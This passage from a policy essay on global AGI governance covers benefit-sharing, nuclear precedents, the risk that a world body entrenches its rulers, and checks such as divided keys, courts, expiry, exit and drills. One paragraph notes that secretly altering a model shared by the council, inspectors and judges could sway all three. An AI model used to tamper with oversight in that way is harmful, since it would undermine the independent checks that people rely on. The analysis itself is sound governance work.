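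Developing countries want to provide pathogen samples only in return for a share of the benefits. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an African proposal to keep samples and data in the country or region they came from. Manufacturers could use them only after signing a contract with the WHO to share benefits.

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, doubts that this would give them much leverage. He argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) that manufacturers can often get a pathogen elsewhere, and that restricting data slows research. He would impose the duty when a manufacturer asks for permission to sell its product, because governments control their own markets.

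Love's argument applies even more strongly to AI, since most countries have customers to offer a frontier developer but no equivalent of a pathogen sample. A group of countries could let a developer sell its models in their markets only if it reserved, say, 10% of its customer-serving capacity for members that could not otherwise afford it. The group would not need a frontier state's consent, but that state could still stop its companies from supplying the service. Governments restricted vaccine exports in 2021, and they would have at least as much reason to keep AI capacity at home during a conflict.

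### Did the nuclear powers share their technology?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Suppliers have kept much of this promise, but not for the most dangerous equipment.

The IAEA has helped well over 100 countries in areas such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and water management. South Korea learned from American companies how to build reactors and later exported four to the United Arab Emirates, where they now generate about a quarter of the electricity. But only about 30 countries have nuclear power stations, partly because the stations cost so much. The treaty gave members a right to the technology but did not create a fund to pay for it.

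Nuclear suppliers became more cautious after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. They formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of equipment for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. Many developing countries see these restrictions as breaking the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group gave them another grievance in 2008 by allowing nuclear trade with India, which had never signed the treaty. Other countries had accepted inspections to get the same benefit.

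The treaty's supporters can fairly say that suppliers shared reactors and medical equipment widely while withholding the technology closest to a bomb. The AI equivalent would be to let countries use a model without giving them its weights. But a country without the weights would depend on its supplier every day, so it would need firmer guarantees than nuclear customers got.

### Could the body entrench its own rulers?

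The remedies would give a world body a lot of power. A single company's windfall payment of $371 billion a year would be about 100 times the UN's regular budget. A body that also controlled AGI could be much more dangerous than the companies it replaced.

Past rulers have needed many people to obey them, but soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak documents and workers can strike. AGI could do these people's jobs, so whoever controlled it would need far less cooperation. It could also watch everyone for signs of revolt. Some dictatorships have fallen to foreign armies, and others have lost their most capable people to freer countries. Under a global authority, there might be no foreign army to intervene and no freer country to move to. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument about world government in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008).

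The body could become a monopoly even if its officials meant well. Glenn (2026) describes how each AI company may think itself more responsible than its rivals and therefore feel a duty to build AGI first. Officials of a world body could use the same reasoning to keep their powers after the emergency had passed. A participant in The Millennium Project's survey raised this worry by asking, "who regulates the regulators?"

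The monopoly argument is strongest against a single project that would own AGI and ban everyone else from building it. It is weaker against an inspectorate, which would have no AGI of its own to misuse. An inspectorate could still favour some members by overlooking their breaches or granting them exceptions, but the favoured state would then gain the monopoly, not the inspectorate.

Supporters of a joint project can also point to what might happen without it. If, for example, there were a 40% chance that one company or state would otherwise gain a monopoly on AGI, and half of such monopolists would abuse it, the project would reduce the danger as long as its own chance of falling into the wrong hands were below 20%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, which is a good reason to look closely at how well the proposed limits would work.

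### Would the limits hold?

**Divided powers** would require several people or states to agree before anyone could use AGI for a major purpose. In MacAskill's plan, at least six of nine founders would have to unlock the models. If each founder had an independent 20% chance of supporting an abuse, there would be a 0.3% chance that at least six would support it. If each had an 80% chance of supporting a proper use, there would be a 91% chance that it could go ahead. But the founders would not decide independently, because they would be the United States and eight of its allies, several of which depend on it for their defence.

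The division could also fail if every institution relied on the same AI. If the council, the inspectors and the judges all used one model to summarise evidence, anyone who secretly altered that model could influence all three.

The seabed regime divides power by interest. Its council has 36 members in four voting groups, and a majority in any group can block an important decision. The main investors have four seats, so three of them can block one. But mining plans that the Authority's experts recommend go ahead unless two thirds of the council, including a majority in every group, vote against them. A similar rule for AI training would protect developers from an abusive council but leave the council very little room to be cautious.

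Courts can check a world body, but slowly. In 2001 the UN Security Council froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of terrorism, and gave him no real chance to contest the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European rule enforcing the freeze. The Security Council created an ombudsperson the following year to review such cases, and Kadi came off the sanctions list in 2012. The EU court was outside the UN and could give orders to European governments. Judges appointed by an AGI authority would be less independent, and they would need access to secret evidence and a way to make the authority obey.

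Expiry dates on the body's powers would limit how long a mistake could last. If the body had a 1% chance each year of falling under the control of a small group, the chance over 50 years would be about 39%. If its powers ended after 20 years, the chance would be about 18%. But a group that already controlled AGI might ignore the deadline, and members can agree to remove it. The 1982 seabed convention required a full review 15 years after commercial mining began, but the 1994 agreement dropped that requirement.

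Expiry has a drawback too, because the race would start again if a ban on dangerous training lapsed. It would be safer to let the body's exclusive right to build AGI expire but keep the inspectors' mandate in force.

Publishing the body's votes, budgets and exceptions, along with the instructions given to its models, would make abuse easier to notice. Methods and weights would have to stay secret. Cryptographic proofs of the kind Anthropic has developed might show that the body was running the model it had announced, without revealing the weights. Outsiders would still need the power to act on what they learned.

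**Exit** would let members leave a body that treated them badly and take their money and chips with them. The threat of leaving would give the body a strong reason to treat members well, but the same right would help a state that wanted to race. Leaving does not necessarily end a state's duties. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, still requires the United States to prevent pollution from seabed mining. AI has no comparable customary law yet, but a treaty could let a state leave the shared project while requiring its largest data centres to stay under inspection throughout a long notice period.

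The physical limits look stronger than the legal ones. Court rulings and deadlines work only if people obey them, whereas a government that hosts part of the body's computing power can switch it off. Even a shutdown would fail if the body already had enough chips elsewhere. All the limits would be more reliable if the body never controlled most of the world's computing power or held the most capable model.

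### What would settle the question?

The body should first find out how much hoarding happens inside companies. Every frontier developer could report in confidence when it began using each model and when it released it. After a year, the body could publish the typical delay without identifying any developer. If the delay was a few weeks, internal models would be a minor problem, but if it was growing towards a year, the published figures for open-weight models would be very misleading.

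Guaranteed access needs a trial during a shortage. A frontier state could reserve 1% of its companies' serving capacity for other countries for two years, with an independent panel to rule on any attempt to cut them off. The trial would be most informative when paying customers wanted that capacity, or when one of the countries had a dispute with the frontier state.

Surprise drills could test the limits on the body itself. Its head would issue an order that broke the body's rules, and only a few observers would know it was a test. These observers would record whether the states holding the keys refused, how quickly a court saw the evidence and whether the host governments cut off the electricity. The body could also start with one minor power that expired after two years, to see whether it gave that power up.

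No drill could show how officials would behave once they controlled AGI. An organisation may obey its members only while it needs their money and chips. The drills should therefore take place before any joint project trains a model that could make the organisation independent of its members.

Two decisions outside AI will give earlier evidence of whether states keep their promises to share. The United States is due to rule on seabed mining this month, and the WHO's members are due to consider the pandemic annex in May 2027. If the United States licenses mining outside the Seabed Authority and the annex fails again, countries without frontier developers will have less reason to accept a promise of future benefits and would do better to demand computing power or money at the start.
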